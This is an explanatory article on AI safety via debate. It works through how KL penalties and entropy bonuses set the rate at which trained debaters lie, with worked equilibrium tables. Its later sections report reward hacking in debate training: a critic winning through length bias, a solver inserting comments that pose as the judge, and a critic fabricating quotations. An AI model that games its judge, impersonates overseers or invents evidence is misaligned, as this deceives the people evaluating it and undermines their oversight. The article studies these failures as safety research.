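# KL-regularized equilibria of two-player zero-sum games and their distance from honest Nash play

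## What are Nash equilibrium and a KL penalty, and why do they meet in AI debate?

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two models argue against each other, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards each model for winning. According to game theory, if this training works, it should settle at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own strategy. Proponents of the method hope that debaters at equilibrium tell the truth.

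Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) often subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the model drifts from a fixed reference model, usually a copy saved before this training, and the drift is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. When both debaters are trained with such a penalty, each maximises its chance of winning minus the penalty, which makes it a different game. Training is then meant to reach the equilibrium of that game, called a KL-regularized equilibrium, where debaters can tell lies that the debate itself does not reward.

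### The debate proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two agents. Both see a question and state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". Each agent maximises its probability of winning, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain equals the other's loss.

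The running example is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument that two motivated opponents chose to pursue, not every consideration about Alaska and Bali.

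A mathematical example shows more exactly why lying could lose. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below some enormous number, and the judge can only add, subtract and test one number at a time for primality. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this with smaller and smaller ranges until, after a manageable number of rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. Alice therefore does best to start with the true count. Irving and colleagues generalise this into a theorem: with optimal play, debate lets a judge restricted to fast computations settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time. They offer the theorem as an analogy and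 do not expect trained models to achieve this.

For human judges and ordinary questions, the debate proposal rests on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, can find approximate Nash equilibria. A KL penalty affects this second hope because it changes which equilibrium self-play is meant to find.

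In the original, small experiment, two agents looked at a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a classifier that saw six pixels in all. Given six random pixels and no debate, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When each agent declared its digit in advance, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language summary of the paper, adds that self-play is not theoretically guaranteed to reach optimal play.

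Debate is now used to train large language models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to play both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic of the solutions, with a weaker, frozen Gemini model as judge. They sampled the judge's vote eight times per debate, then gave the solver a reward of r, the fraction of votes it won, and the critic 1 − r. These rewards sum to one, but subtracting a half from each makes the game zero-sum without changing the players' incentives.

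Irving and colleagues note that in deployment the process can stop once the agents have stated their answers, without a debate. This makes the honesty of those answers more important, because a model that has learned to open with a lie one time in ten will do so with no opponent there to object.

### Payoffs, equilibria and exploitability

A finite two-player zero-sum game can be written as a payoff matrix A. Each row is one of Alice's options and each column is one of Bob's. When Alice plays row i and Bob plays column j, Alice receives A_ij and Bob receives −A_ij. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* that games with several moves can be written the same way, if each row or column is a complete plan covering every situation the player might face. Nobody could write down this matrix for a debate in natural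 language, but the definitions still apply to it.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the rows, written x, or over the columns, written y. A language model samples its output at random, so a debater plays a mixed strategy by default. Alice's expected payoff is xᵀAy, the average of the entries of A weighted by the probability of each pair of choices.

A pair (x\*, y\*) is a Nash equilibrium if, for every alternative x and y,

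xᵀAy\* ≤ x\*ᵀAy\* ≤ x\*ᵀAy.

The left inequality means that Alice cannot raise her payoff against y\*, and the right one means that Bob cannot lower it against x\*. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has a value v, a payoff that Alice can guarantee herself and that Bob can stop her from exceeding.

All Nash equilibria of such a game have this same value, and players can exchange strategies between them. The proof takes two lines. Let (x\*, y\*) and (x′, y′) both be equilibria. Bob cannot gain by leaving y\* for y′, and Alice cannot gain by leaving x′ for x\*, so

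x\*ᵀAy\* ≤ x\*ᵀAy′ ≤ x′ᵀAy′.

Swapping the roles of the two equilibria gives the same chain in the other direction, so all the quantities are equal. Since x\* guarantees Alice at least v and y′ holds her to at most v, the pair (x\*, y′) is also an equilibrium. A debater can therefore play an equilibrium strategy without knowing which equilibrium its opponent has chosen. This can fail in games that are not zero-sum. For example, two drivers can collide if one follows the equilibrium where everyone keeps left and the other follows the one where everyone keeps right. Although all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, some may involve lying and others not.

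"Honest Nash play" means playing a Nash equilibrium strategy that gives and defends the true answer in the debate game. Whether such a strategy exists depends on the debate's protocol and judge.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from equilibrium. For Alice it is v minus her payoff against the opponent who hurts her most, and Bob's is defined the same way from his side. For a pair of strategies, exploitability is the sum of the two shortfalls:

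max over x′ of x′ᵀAy − min over y′ of xᵀAy′.

The value v cancels, so one can calculate the sum without knowing v. The sum is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Conventions differ, so some published figures are half as large for the same play. For example, *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) uses the average of the two shortfalls.

### The KL penalty

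KL divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. For a strategy x and a reference x₀ it is

KL(x‖x₀) = Σ x(a) ln( x(a) / x₀(a) ),

with the sum running over all actions a. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

If a reference model answers a question truthfully half the time and lies the other half, a trained model that is truthful 90% of the time has a KL divergence from it of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. A model that is always truthful has a divergence of ln 2, about 0.693. Going from 90% to 100% truthful therefore adds about 0.325, nearly as much as going from 50% to 90%. If the reference model were truthful only 10% of the time, the divergence of an always truthful model would be ln 10, about 2.30, and if the reference never gave the true answer, the divergence would be infinite.

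The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. In this example, putting the reference first, KL(x₀‖x), gives 0.511, while the usual order, KL(x‖x₀), gives 0.368. Language-model training normally puts the trained policy first, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the penalty then acts only where the policy places probability. The policy incurs a fairly small penalty for dropping one of the reference's common outputs, but a large one for adopting an output that the reference almost never produced.

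All three authors of the debate proposal were also among the authors who brought this penalty into the fine-tuning of language models on human preferences. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a reward model to imitate human judgments and then trained a language model to score well on it. From the reward for each piece of text they subtracted a coefficient times the logarithm of the ratio between the text's probability under the trained model and its probability under the original one. Averaged over the trained model's own output, that logarithm is the KL divergence. The model therefore maximises

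expected reward − τ KL(x‖x₀),

where the temperature τ sets the exchange rate between reward and drift. (Papers on language models usually write β for it.) A high temperature keeps the model close to the reference.

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps some randomness in the output. It keeps the text coherent and on topic, which their human raters were not asked to check. It also stops the model from producing text so unlike the reward model's training data that the scores are meaningless. Learning to exploit errors in the reward instead of doing the task is now called reward hacking.

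The penalty is common but far from universal. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that it slows training and may not improve performance, and that some recent projects have dropped it for tasks where a fixed rule can check the answer. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, found that the penalty mainly hindered training. But Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping it invites reward hacking when the reward comes from a learned reward model or a language model judge, and they propose a different safeguard for those cases.

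Debate is one of those cases, since its reward is a judge's opinion. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge was biased toward length. The team fixed this with word limits, and they think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless something restricts the players. A KL penalty is another such restriction, and related work already uses one. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) describes a zero-sum game in which one role of a model, the challenger, writes tasks to defeat the other role. The penalty there also keeps the challenger from producing meaningless adversarial strings. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a small language model as the prover in a debate protocol, with a KL penalty toward its base model. Their debaters drifted into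 uninformative or exploitative play. They attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives at equilibrium and what gradient-based training can learn.

### A two-answer debate

A small game with invented numbers shows how the definitions above fit together. Alice and Bob each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to defend the true answer or a lie. An honest debater beats a liar with probability 0.7. If both are honest or both lie, each wins with probability 0.5. The table gives Alice's probability of winning and, in brackets, her payoff, which is that probability minus 0.5 so that the game is zero-sum.

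| | Bob is honest | Bob lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice is honest | 0.5 (0) | 0.7 (+0.2) |
| Alice lies | 0.3 (−0.2) | 0.5 (0) |

If Alice is honest with probability p and Bob with probability q, Alice's expected payoff is 0.2(p − q) and Bob's is 0.2(q − p). Each debater gains by being honest more often, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to always be honest. The value of the game is 0, meaning that each debater wins half the time. The honesty margin, Δ, is the expected payoff from honesty minus the expected payoff from lying when the opponent plays their equilibrium strategy. Here Δ = 0.2, and in this game it is the same against every opponent.

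A debater who is honest with probability p has an exploitability of 0.2(1 − p), since an honest opponent does best against it. Two debaters who each lie half the time therefore have a joint exploitability of 0.2, but each wins half of their debates, as two honest debaters would, so self-play win rates can't be used to distinguish the two pairs. Kenton and colleagues had the same problem when checking whether their players were still learning, so they matched earlier and later versions of the solver and the critic against each other.

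We now add a penalty with τ = 0.1, using the earlier reference, which is truthful half the time. Moving from the reference to complete honesty raises Alice's payoff by 0.1 and incurs a penalty of 0.1 × 0.693 = 0.069, for a net gain of 0.031. Moving only to 90% honesty raises her payoff by 0.08, but the penalty is only 0.037, for a net gain of 0.043. She therefore does better by lying one time in ten than by never lying, even though each lie lowers her chance of winning.

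In this game the penalty only does harm, since the judge already favours the truth. If the judge instead had a weakness that let the liar win 70% of the time, both debaters would always lie without a penalty, and the same penalty with the same reference would keep them honest some of the time. So does tying both debaters to a reference make them more honest, or does it only add some dishonesty to a strategy that would otherwise have been honest?

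## What does an equilibrium look like when both players are tied to a reference?

Economists described the simplest case of this equilibrium to explain how people behave in laboratory games, where they rarely play a Nash equilibrium exactly. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, assumed that people choose better options more often than worse ones and expect their opponents to do the same. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each player responds in this imperfect way to the other's actual mixed strategy, including its mistakes.

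### The logit formula

The most common version is the logit QRE. Let Q(a) be Alice's expected payoff from action a against Bob's mixed strategy. She plays a with probability

x(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ),

with the sum running over all her actions b. Bob does the same with his own payoffs. Only differences in payoff matter. With τ = 0.1, Alice plays an action that earns 0.1 less than her best one about 2.7 times less often than the best, and an action that earns 0.3 less about 20 times less often.

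*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) derives the formula by assuming that each player misjudges the payoff of every action by a random amount and picks the action that looks best. If these errors are independent and all follow the same extreme-value distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities are exactly those above. The more payoff a player would lose by choosing an action instead of the best one, the less likely the player is to choose it by mistake.

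Goeree and colleagues write the formula with a precision λ = 1/τ and note that doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling the precision. The effect of a given temperature therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. The same τ regularizes play twice as strongly when a win pays 1 and a loss pays 0 as when they pay 1 and −1.

### From random errors to a reference model

The logit formula also fits a player who makes no errors. Suppose Alice receives a bonus for randomness and maximises xᵀAy + τH(x), where H(x) = −Σ x(a) ln x(a) is the entropy of her strategy. Entropy is largest when she plays all her actions equally often. The logit formula then gives her best strategy, so a logit QRE is exactly a Nash equilibrium of the game with an entropy bonus. Sokota and colleagues define the QRE this way.

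The entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty for diverging from uniform play. If Alice has n actions, the KL divergence of x from the uniform distribution is ln n − H(x), so the two objectives differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect her choice. Replacing the uniform distribution with any reference x₀ for Alice and y₀ for Bob gives the general KL-regularized equilibrium.

Alice now maximises xᵀAy − τKL(x‖x₀), and Bob maximises −xᵀAy − τKL(y‖y₀). These two objectives don't sum to zero, since both players pay penalties. But Alice has no control over Bob's penalty, so adding it to her objective changes nothing about her best strategy, and the same is true for Bob. Both players can therefore share one objective,

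xᵀAy − τKL(x‖x₀) + τKL(y‖y₀),

which Alice maximises and Bob minimises. The equilibrium is a saddle point, where neither can improve on it alone. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) uses the same definition for games with several stages.

To find Alice's best response, fix Bob's strategy y, so that Q(a) is entry a of the vector Ay. Now move a tiny probability ε from action b to action a. Her expected payoff changes by ε(Q(a) − Q(b)). Her penalty changes by τε times the difference between ln(x(a)/x₀(a)) and ln(x(b)/x₀(b)). At her best response no such move helps, so the quantity

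Q(a) − τ ln(x(a)/x₀(a))

must be the same for every action. Solving for x(a), and scaling the probabilities so that they sum to one, gives

x(a) = x₀(a) exp(Q(a)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of x₀(b) exp(Q(b)/τ) over all her actions b. Bob's formula is the same, with y₀ in place of x₀ and his own payoffs, the entries of −Aᵀx, in place of Q. Each player's payoffs depend on the other's strategy, so an equilibrium is a pair (x, y) that satisfies both formulas at once, known as a fixed point. If the reference is uniform, x₀(a) cancels and the logit formula returns.

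If the reference gives one action nine times the probability of another, Alice plays the two equally often only when the less likely action's expected payoff is τ ln 9 higher. With τ = 0.1, that difference is about 0.22.

### Full support and a single solution

Every action that the reference plays keeps some probability at equilibrium, because an exponential is never zero. As x(a) falls toward zero, ln(x(a)/x₀(a)) falls without limit, so moving a small enough amount of probability onto an unplayed action always reduces the penalty by more than it could reduce the payoff. If payoffs differ by at most R, then x(a) is at least x₀(a) exp(−R/τ). With R = 1 and τ = 0.1, an action keeps at least about 1/22,000 of its reference probability. An action that the reference never plays has zero probability at any temperature.

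An equilibrium always exists, since each player's response changes smoothly with the other's strategy and a standard fixed-point theorem applies. In a zero-sum game the equilibrium is also unique, which we can prove from the formula in four steps. Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria.

1. Take the logarithm of Alice's formula at each equilibrium and subtract. For every action, τ ln(x(a)/x′(a)) equals the difference between her two payoffs, (Ay)ₐ − (Ay′)ₐ, plus a constant.
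2. Multiply by x(a) − x′(a) and add up over all actions. The constant disappears because both strategies sum to one, leaving τ[KL(x‖x′) + KL(x′‖x)] = (x − x′)ᵀA(y − y′).
3. Do the same for Bob. His payoffs are the negative of Alice's, so τ[KL(y‖y′) + KL(y′‖y)] = −(x − x′)ᵀA(y − y′).
4. Add the two equations. The right-hand sides cancel, so the four divergences sum to zero. A KL divergence can't be negative, so all four are zero and the two equilibria are the same.

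*Beyond Pessimism* (2026) uses this cancellation in a proof about learning such games from recorded data. *NashPG* (2025) treats the equilibrium as a function of the references, with each pair of references giving exactly one pair of strategies at a given temperature. Two debaters under a KL penalty therefore have a single equilibrium, even if the debate without the penalty has several.

The cancellation fails when the game is not zero-sum. Goeree and colleagues give an example where two players each choose high or low effort, and the lower of the two efforts determines the benefit to both. This game has three logit equilibria, in which the probability of high effort is close to 0, about 0.37 and close to 1.

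In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained one language model to slip errors into correct mathematical reasoning and another to detect them, each with a KL penalty toward its pretrained starting model. The detector improved the accuracy of the models it supervised by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest alternative. The two rewards don't sum to a constant, but they infer that the equilibrium is unique because the penalty makes each player's objective strongly concave, which gives each player a single best response to any opponent. The effort game also has this property, yet it has three equilibria. Their inference would also need a penalty strong enough to outweigh the part of the rewards that is not zero-sum.

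### Matching pennies with unequal payoffs

In the two-answer debate, honesty earned 0.2 more whatever the opponent did, so one could work out each debater's strategy separately. In most games the two formulas depend on each other. Consider matching pennies with invented payoffs. Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Bob pays Alice 4 if both show heads, 1 if both show tails, and nothing if the coins differ. Let p be the probability that Alice shows heads and q the probability that Bob does. Heads earns Alice 4q and tails earns her 1 − q, while heads costs Bob 4p and tails costs him 1 − p. If both references are 50/50, the formulas become

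ln(p/(1 − p)) = (5q − 1)/τ and ln(q/(1 − q)) = (1 − 5p)/τ.

Solving them together numerically gives these strategies:

| Temperature τ | Alice shows heads | Bob shows heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infinite (the reference) | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 53% | 46% |
| 1 | 49% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 18% |
| Zero (Nash equilibrium) | 20% | 20% |

At a very high temperature, exp(Q(a)/τ) is close to 1 for every action, so each player plays almost exactly the reference. As the temperature falls, even small differences in payoff heavily favor the better action, and the players approach a Nash equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey proved this for the logit QRE. If a game has several Nash equilibria, the reference can affect which one the players approach. If the reference gives an action zero probability, they approach a Nash equilibrium of the game without that action.

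The path between the extremes is curved, so one can't find a regularized equilibrium by averaging the reference and the Nash strategy. Alice first moves away from her Nash strategy, because Bob still shows heads often enough to make heads attractive. Bob's probability of showing heads drops below its Nash value and then rises back to it.

At the Nash equilibrium, Alice's mix depends only on Bob's payoffs. She shows heads one time in five because any other mix would give Bob a reason to prefer one side. Under a penalty, her mix also depends on her own payoffs. Separating the two effects requires changing one player's payoffs alone, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Suppose Alice's payoffs stay the same, but Bob receives 1 when the coins differ and nothing when they match. With τ = 1, Alice shows heads 72% of the time, up from 49% in the original game, although her own payoffs haven't changed.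 If her payoff for matching on heads then falls from 4 to 1, she returns to 50%. Her Nash strategy is 50% in both versions.

The economist Jack Ochs ran an experiment on the version in which only Alice's payoffs are unequal. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, repeated McKelvey and Palfrey's analysis of the results. In the Nash equilibrium, people in Alice's role choose the high-paying option 50% of the time and people in Bob's role choose it 20% of the time. In rounds 33 to 48 they actually chose it 61% and 30% of the time, the same percentages as in the best-fitting logit QRE. The fit was worse in the first 16 rounds, when people in Alice's role chose the option 53% of the time, compared with a fitted 62%. In the last four rounds they chose it only 46% of the time, below the Nash prediction.

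A player's mix also depends on the opponent's reference. In the zero-sum version with τ = 1, if Alice's reference shows heads 90% of the time and Bob's stays at 50/50, Alice shows heads 81% of the time. Bob shows heads 5% of the time, down from 19%, even though his payoffs and reference haven't changed.

### A game with several moves

*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) tested a game-playing algorithm called KLENT on a count-up game. Two players take turns adding 1 or 2 to a total that starts at 0, and the first to reach 7 or more wins. A player who faces a total of 1 or 4 loses against perfect play, and a player who faces 6 wins with either move. Exactly one of the two moves wins from 0, 2, 3 and 5.

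Ota and colleagues calculated the QRE at temperatures of 0.03 and 1.0, and found the first close to perfect play and the second noticeably softer. This is an agent quantal response equilibrium (AQRE) because the players make a soft choice at each turn, not once for the whole game. KLENT also has a KL penalty toward its own latest policy, but that only slows policy changes. The entropy bonus determines which policy it converges to, and at a temperature of 1.0 the learned policy settled at the calculated equilibrium.

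The figures below come from working out the probabilities by hand, not from the KLENT paper. The calculation starts at the end of the game and counts a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Total the player faces | Winning move | Chance of playing it at τ = 0.03 | Chance of playing it at τ = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | add 2 | almost 100% | 88% |
| 3 | add 1 | almost 100% | 84% |
| 2 | add 2 | almost 100% | 81% |
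| 0 | add 1 | almost 100% | 77% |

At τ = 0.03, a player who faces a total of 5 misses the win about once in 10²⁹ games. At τ = 1.0, mistakes are common, and most common at the start. The wrong move at a total of 5 guarantees the opponent a win, so the two moves differ in value by the full 2 points. At a total of 0, both players may still make several mistakes, which reduces the difference to about 1.2. Players are therefore less likely to avoid an early mistake. The first player always wins under perfect play, but wins only about 66% of the time at τ = 1.0.

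### Human error or deliberate penalty

Economists use the temperature to describe how imprecisely people choose, and they estimate it from behaviour. The estimate can vary widely with the method. For the last four rounds of Ochs's experiment, Turocy found that one standard method gave a temperature of practically zero, meaning exact Nash play, while another gave infinity, meaning purely random play. In machine learning, developers choose both the temperature and the reference.

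Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok showed that a QRE can fit any behaviour if the errors may follow any distribution. Goeree and colleagues reply that the usual assumption, the same error distribution for every action, rules out many patterns. A non-uniform reference drops that assumption, since it favours some actions from the outset. Any pair of strategies that uses every action can then be the equilibrium, if we set x₀(a) proportional to x(a) exp(−Q(a)/τ) and y₀ likewise. So we cannot use the fixed-point formula to predict a debater's honesty without knowing the reference model.

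Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined the two traditions by using a model of human play as the reference. In their method, piKL, each player maximises its payoff minus a penalty on its KL divergence from a policy trained to imitate people. With a uniform reference, piKL leads to the logit QRE. They proved that the divergence from the imitation policy is eventually at most a constant divided by τ, and that in two-player zero-sum games the result is an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error proportional to τ.

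They tested piKL on Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and conquest, without messages between players. With a temperature of 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. With a temperature of 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and predicted human moves better. These results don't show that a penalty strengthens play in a debate, because Diplomacy is not a two-player zero-sum game. The six opponents also all played the imitation policy, so staying close to human habits could help. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) later combined piKL with reinforcement learning.

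The mathematics is the same under both readings, but the remedies differ. People in a QRE lose payoff through their errors, and would do better if they learned to judge payoffs more precisely. A debater at a KL-regularized equilibrium has already maximised the objective its developers set. If the formula gives a lie a probability of 10%, longer training or a better optimiser won't lower that probability. The developers would have to change the temperature, the reference or the rewards.

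## How often does an anchored debater lie when honesty would win?

A debater under a KL penalty keeps telling some lies as long as its reference model does, and the best-response formula gives the exact rate. Alice plays each action a with probability x₀(a) exp(Q(a)/τ) / Z, and Z is the same for every action. If we divide her probability of lying by her probability of answering honestly, Z cancels:

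x(lie) / x(honest) = [x₀(lie) / x₀(honest)] × exp(−Δ/τ).

Alice's odds of lying are therefore the reference policy's odds of lying times exp(−Δ/τ), where Δ is the honesty margin against the strategy Bob plays at the regularized equilibrium. If these odds are o, Alice lies with probability o/(1 + o), which is called the residual lying probability when Δ is positive.

### What the two factors do

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as generalized Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior and the reward as evidence. With Δ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, the evidence favors honesty by a factor of e², about 7.4. Because this factor is finite, a debater whose reference sometimes lies will still lie sometimes.

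Halving the reference's odds of lying halves the trained debater's odds at any temperature. If the developers later make the trained model the new reference, the odds are multiplied by exp(−Δ/τ) again. A true answer that the reference never gives stays at zero probability. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes the same barrier in ordinary reinforcement learning, where training can't amplify a correct solution that the model never produces. The formula also doesn't distinguish lies from mistakes. If the reference finds the true answer to a hard question once in a thousand attempts, its odds of "lying" are 999 to 1.

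The second factor depends only on the ratio of margin to temperature. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. Each time the margin grows by 2.3τ, the odds of lying fall by a factor of ten. They also note that outputs with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference. So if the judge can't tell truth from lies and the margin Δ is zero, the debater lies exactly as often as its reference, however low the temperature is.

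In the two-answer debate from earlier, an honest debater beats a liar 70% of the time and Δ = 0.2. Suppose the reference lies 30% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. The formula then gives these rates:

| Temperature τ | exp(−Δ/τ) | Odds of lying | Probability of lying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infinite (the reference) | 1 | 0.43 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 26% |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 14% |
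| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.058 | 5.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.0078 | 0.8% |
| Zero (Nash equilibrium) | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A moderately lower temperature makes lies much rarer. In this game the lying rate falls below 1% at τ ≈ 0.053 and below one in a million at τ ≈ 0.015. GX-Chen and colleagues give τ = 0.001 as an example of weak regularization. At that temperature, practically no lies remain if the margin is 0.2, but the lying rate is still 5.5% if the margin is 0.002. Whether the remaining lies matter in practice therefore depends on how large the margins are in real debates.

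### Why the opponent drops out

Alice gains 0.2 by being honest whether Bob is honest or lies, so her lying rates in the table don't depend on how often he lies or on his reference.

This holds for any debate with two answers in which both debaters have the same options and the judge treats them alike. If an honest debater earns d against a liar, the liar earns −d, and two debaters who make the same choice each earn zero. Switching from lying to honesty therefore gains d whether the opponent is honest or lying.

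The pattern fails when the judge treats the debaters differently. Suppose the judge sides with an honest Bob against a lying Alice 90% of the time, but with an honest Alice against a lying Bob only 70% of the time. Alice's margin is then 0.4 against an honest Bob and 0.2 against a lying one, so we must solve the two players' formulas together, as in matching pennies. With τ = 0.1 and the same 30% references, Alice lies 0.9% of the time and Bob 5.4%.

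### One truth and 999 lies

Most questions have many false answers. In the debate about prime numbers, for example, every count but one is wrong. The total odds of lying are the sum of x₀(a) exp(Q(a)/τ) over all the lies, divided by the same sum over the honest arguments. If all lies earn the same payoff and all honest arguments earn Δ more, this reduces to the original formula, with the reference's total probability of lying in place of the probability of a single lie.

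Rad and colleagues prove that the KL divergence in the penalty splits exactly into one term for the total probability of wrong answers and further terms for how the policy divides probability among the wrong answers and among the right ones. When all the answers in a group earn the same, the debater does best to copy the reference's proportions within that group, which makes the further terms zero. A reference that puts 30% on a single lie and one that spreads 30% over 999 lies therefore both lead to a 5.5% chance of lying when Δ/τ = 2.

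A uniform reference gives a very different result. Suppose a debater can make one honest argument or tell any of 999 lies, again with Δ/τ = 2. The uniform reference puts 99.9% of its probability on lies, which is odds of 999 to 1. Multiplying by 0.135 gives odds of 135 to 1, so the debater lies about 99% of the time. It is 7.4 times more likely to make the honest argument than to tell any particular lie, but it still usually lies because there are 999 lies to choose from. With Δ = 0.2, it is honest at least half the time only if the temperature is below 0.029.

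An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty toward uniform play, so it has this problem too. Its effect also depends on how we list the options. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) discusses the economist Gérard Debreu's old objection to logit models. He showed that adding a duplicate of one option can greatly change the predicted shares. If we reword one lie in 999 ways and count each version as a separate action, a debater with an entropy bonus lies more. A language model used as the reference already divides its probability for the lie among the wordings, so the total stays the same.

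Researchers have found a similar effect when training language models with entropy bonuses, at the level of tokens, the word fragments that a model builds text from. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, explain that a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 150,000, so the bonus adds very little probability to each unsuitable token but a substantial amount in total. They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With answers of up to 512 tokens, the model scored 64.12% without a bonus and almost zero with the strongest one. Weak bonuses helped when answers were short.

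*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) bounds the loss from an entropy bonus. The bound grows as possible responses become more numerous and good ones become rarer. In an artificial task with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when only 1 or 5 were. These experiments measured nonsense and wrong solutions, which a judge may reject more easily than a persuasive lie. They support the idea that the small probabilities of many bad responses can add up, but they don't measure how often a debater would deceive.

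Some training setups combine a KL penalty with an entropy bonus, as Juneja and colleagues did for each model. If the bonus has weight c, the best response becomes proportional to x₀(a)^(τ/(τ+c)) exp(Q(a)/(τ+c)). The bonus raises the effective temperature and flattens the reference, which shifts probability toward whichever kind of answer has more variants. With the reference that spreads 30% evenly over 999 lies, Δ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, the debater lies 5.5% of the time without a bonus, 12% with c = 0.01, and 88% with c = 0.1.

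### When the judge prefers the lie

If a lie earns more than the truth, Δ is negative and exp(−Δ/τ) is greater than one. In the two-answer game with Δ = −0.2, τ = 0.1 and a reference that lies 30% of the time, the odds of lying rise from 0.43 to 3.2, and the debater lies 76% of the time. The debater therefore lies more often than the reference but less often than a Nash player, who would always lie.

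Rad and colleagues prove a similar result for a single model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They measure the judge's quality as the rate at which it accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. This difference equals the honesty margin when there is no opponent and acceptance earns a reward of one. Without a KL penalty, accuracy rises toward 100% if the difference is positive and falls toward zero if it is negative, and the size of the difference affects only the speed. With a KL penalty and a negative difference, the model ends up wrong more often than its reference but still right some of the time. GRPO rescales rewards during training, so the equilibrium differs numerically from the odds formula, but in both cases a penalty makes the final result depend on the size of the margin.

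The next table applies the odds formula to a mostly honest and a mostly dishonest reference, with τ = 0.1.

| | Judge favors the truth (Δ = +0.2) | Judge favors the lie (Δ = −0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference lies 10% of the time | 1.5% lies | 45% lies |
| Reference lies 90% of the time | 55% lies | 98.5% lies |
| No penalty (Nash equilibrium) | 0% lies | 100% lies |

A penalty that keeps the debater close to an honest reference does little harm if the judge is good and prevents more than half of the lies if the judge is bad. If the reference is dishonest, the debater lies more than half the time, even though the judge favors the truth.

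The sign of the margin can change during training as a model discovers new ways to win. When Kenton and colleagues trained their solver without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It had learned to insert comments posing as the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. With a critic, the solver didn't do this late in training, and its accuracy stayed near its peak. But when the team weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. So the same debate can favor honesty in one role and bluffing in the other.

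If the reference includes a rare but convincing lie, lowering the temperature can make the debater lie more. Suppose the reference is honest 70% of the time, tells ordinary lies 29.7% of the time and tells a convincing lie 0.3% of the time. Ordinary lies earn 0.2 less than honesty, and the convincing one earns 0.2 more. The debater lies 14% of the time at τ = 0.2 and 8% at τ = 0.1, but the rate rises to 19% at τ = 0.05 and 99% at τ = 0.02. Lying falls at first because the debater tells fewer ordinary lies, then rises because it chooses the convincing one more often.

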